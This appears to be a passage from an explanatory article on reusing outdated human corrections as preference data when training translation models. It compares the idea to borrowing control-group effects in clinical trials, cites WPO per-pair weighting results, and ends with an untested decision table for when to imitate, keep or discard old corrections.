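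Imitating an old correction is like borrowing the 40%. Learning only that the correction is better than the old translation is like borrowing the odds ratio, with the new model's own response corresponding to today's control group. The FDA borrowed a difference for a similar reason when it analyzed belimumab. The analogy isn't mathematically exact, because StalePO doesn't estimate a treatment effect.

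A difference can also become outdated, as interferon's survival benefit did between the two melanoma trials. In translation, a grammatical correction doesn't help a model that no longer makes the error, and a new style guide could make the original translation preferable to the corrected one.

A single weight on a whole dataset can't separate these cases, because it discounts every part of a correction equally, including the parts that are still right about style. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) weighted each pair by its probability under the current model, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.2% with DPO to 33.8%. But even one weight per pair may be too coarse. A correction in a style that the new model seldom uses would get a low weight, even if that style is what the model most needs to learn.

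A developer could decide how to use old corrections by asking today's judges to compare a few hundred of them with both the old output and the new model's output. The table is a rough guide based on the experiments above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Correction against old output | Correction against new model's output | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
| Still better | Better on most qualities | Imitate it, or use ordinary DPO |
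| Still better | Worse overall, better on a few qualities | Keep the ordering for those qualities, without imitation |
| Still better | Worse on every quality | Leave it out of training |
| No longer better | Any result | Discard the label or collect a new one |
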